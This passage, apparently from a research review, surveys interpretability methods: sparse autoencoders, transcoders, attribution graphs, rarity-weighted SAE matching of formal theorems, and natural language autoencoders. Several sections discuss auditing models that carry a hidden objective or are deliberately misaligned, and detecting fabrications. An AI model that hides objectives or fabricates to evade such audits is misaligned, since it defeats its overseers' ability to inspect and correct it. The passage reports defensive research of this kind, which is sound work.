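The toxic persona latent worked well for steering, but this may be unusual. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) removed the same latent in many contexts and compared how the model's scores for possible next tokens changed. It tested three SAE designs with about 65,000 latents each on Gemma 2 2B and found that few latents had a consistent effect.

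The results depended on what the latents seemed to do. Those involved in recalling facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had structured effects, usually spread over several directions. Those involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt had mostly diffuse effects, which makes sense because the word to copy changes with the prompt.

A latent can therefore have an accurate description and a measurable effect without being a reliable way to control the model. But the test may be too strict for personas. A model could express the same hostility with different words in different conversations, so the effect would look inconsistent when measured token by token.

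### When the problem is unknown

The obvious test of the defence is an audit in which the investigators don't know what is wrong. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had teams search for a model's hidden objective, with and without SAEs. Semantic search over the training data succeeded, which weakens the case for SAEs when auditors have that data, but outside auditors often won't have it.

Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is weaker evidence against using SAEs for discovery. SAEs did no better than a pair of contrasting prompts in that work, but the task was steering, and the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to suppress.

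### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE can list what a model represents at one point, but not how the next layer uses it. To trace a computation through an MLP layer, one would have to follow many latents through neurons that combine them nonlinearly. A transcoder replaces that layer with something easier to follow. It reads the layer's input x and predicts its output:

z = ReLU(Ex + c)

MLP(x) ≈ Dz + b

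A latent's row of E determines what it responds to, and its column of D determines what it adds to the residual stream, so researchers can calculate how one latent affects another in a later layer. If the first fires at strength z and writes in direction d, and the second reads in direction e, the direct contribution is z(d·e). With a strength of 2 and a dot product of 0.4, the first latent adds 0.8 to the second's value before the ReLU. In practice, researchers must also account for the scaling between layers, which they hold fixed at its value for the prompt.

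Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads at one layer and contributes to the MLP output there and at every later layer. One latent can therefore represent a feature that separate transcoders might have to represent again at each layer, which shortens the chain of steps.

Anthropic uses these latents to build attribution graphs, which show how a model produced its answer to a particular prompt. Each node is an input token, an active latent, a possible output or a transcoder error, and each link represents one node's contribution to another. A full graph is too large to read, so researchers keep the parts that matter most to the answer and often group related latents by hand.

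*Position* describes two examples from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. In one, a model wrote a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were already active at the end of the first line, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. In the other, a model added 36 and 59. One latent represented a final digit of 5 and another represented a sum of roughly 40 and 50, and together they led to 95.

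Lindsey and colleagues confirmed the rhyme planning by intervening on the model. *Position* doesn't mention a comparison with a method that needs no dictionary. A probe could test for the planned word once someone suspects that a model plans its rhymes, but the graph can suggest that idea to begin with. These examples are one of the two main successes in Peng and colleagues' argument, although strictly speaking they come from transcoders rather than sparse autoencoders.

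Transcoders are still sparse dictionaries, so they have many of the same defects as SAEs. They can have dead latents, split features into narrower ones and leave part of the computation in the error nodes. Absorption is a particular problem in a graph. If a latent for "rabbit" fires in place of the more general one for words rhyming with "it", the graph may no longer show why the model chose that word.

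Replacing the MLP adds another risk, because a transcoder can predict the layer's output without computing it in the same way. The basic method also holds the attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. In the discussion that Marks started, one commenter welcomed the cross-layer work partly because it seemed to accept manual corrections and no longer assumed that dictionaries would find the model's "true basis". The commenter thought it was unclear whether these methods suggest better hypotheses than techniques that don't need access to the model's internals.

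### Matching formal statements by rare latents

In October 2026, Yang, Meng and colleagues used SAEs to match items that different systems record in different notations, such as the same theorem in the proof languages Lean 4 and Metamath (*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*). SAEs did well on this task, which doesn't quite fit the distinction between discovery and action.

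A language model reads each item, and an existing SAE turns its activations into latent values, which the method averages over tokens. The method then multiplies each latent's value by a rarity weight:

weight = ln(N / (1 + m))

where N is the number of items in the collection and m is the number on which the latent fires. In a collection of 1,000 items, a latent that fires on nine gets a weight of 4.6, while one that fires on 999 gets zero. Finally, the method compares the weighted codes by cosine similarity and picks the closest match.

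The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B with an SAE of about 131,000 latents. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the correct match comes first, 0.5 when it comes second, and so on.

| Lean 4 to | Text matching | Dense activations | SAE, unweighted | Random dictionary, weighted | SAE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle | 0.825 | 0.912 | 0.882 | 0.865 | 0.961 |
| Metamath | 0.615 | 0.210 | 0.095 | 0.146 | 0.661 |
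| HOL Light | 0.741 | 0.539 | 0.493 | 0.349 | 0.898 |

Without the weighting, the SAE did worse than dense activations on 15 of 18 comparisons across all the tasks, which also covered code, tables and ontologies. Weighting probably helps because it reduces the influence of latents that fire on nearly everything. Weighting alone is not enough, though, since a random dictionary with the same weighting did worse than dense activations on every task. Learned latents had a much clearer advantage here than in Korznikov and colleagues' tests with partly random SAEs.

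Comparing the weighted SAE only with dense activations overstates the Metamath result. Simple text matching scored 0.615 on that task, so the weighted SAE beat the best alternative in the table by less than 0.05. Gemma's dense activations also did unusually badly on this task. With Llama 3.1 8B, dense activations scored 0.646 and the weighted SAE 0.787. The HOL Light result is more convincing because the weighted SAE was well ahead of both alternatives.

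A specialised retrieval model is probably the better choice for someone who only wants the best matches for theorems. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 0.97 to 0.99 on the formal mathematics tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised some of the public test data, but unlike the SAE, it was also trained to rank matching texts. The SAE's advantage is that its latents show why two texts match. When it matched a category for train stations with one called "RailwayStation", two latents for railroads and stations accounted for 93% of the similarity.

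A change to SAE training gave more mixed results. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) shows that two SAEs with the same error and sparsity can preserve different information for linear classifiers. Deshpande added a term to the training loss that penalises changes in what such classifiers would predict. On GPT-2 small, this reduced those changes by about 11% without making reconstruction worse. But in a test on a Pythia model, classifiers limited to a few latents did no better than with an ordinary SAE, so preserving more information in the reconstruction doesn't necessarily put each concept into its own latent.

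### Have natural language autoencoders replaced them?

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that describes activations in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs and attribution graphs have taught the company a lot, but that people still have to interpret the tools' complicated outputs.

A natural language autoencoder uses two adapted copies of the subject model. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The description takes the place of the few active latents in an SAE, so nobody has to build a dictionary and label its entries.

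Early results for audits were promising. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with natural language autoencoders outperformed the baselines and could succeed without the model's training data, an advantage over semantic search, which needs that data.

However, a description can help reconstruct an activation without truly explaining it, because it might contain enough clues to identify the activation but also include invented details. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises this objection in its title. SAE descriptions can also be wrong, but a researcher can check a latent's description against its activations on as many texts as they like. This kind of check is harder with a natural language autoencoder because it writes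 a new description for each activation.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce false claims, among other problems. They tested whether the descriptions could be used to find knowledge that the model hadn't stated, or to detect a misleading hint or a fabrication. Using activations from several layers and tokens was one of the changes that improved the results. All the scores rose early in training, but extended training could make some of the auditing scores worse, so more optimisation didn't always make the tool more useful, as with SAEs.

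Anthropic has continued to publish work on SAEs since announcing its new method. Its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 include preliminary work from its fellows programme on SAEs that average over a turn of conversation. In May, Neuronpedia (2026) announced its collaboration with Anthropic on natural language autoencoders and promised more SAEs in the same post. It advertised more SAEs again in June, though its July and August headlines featured other tools.
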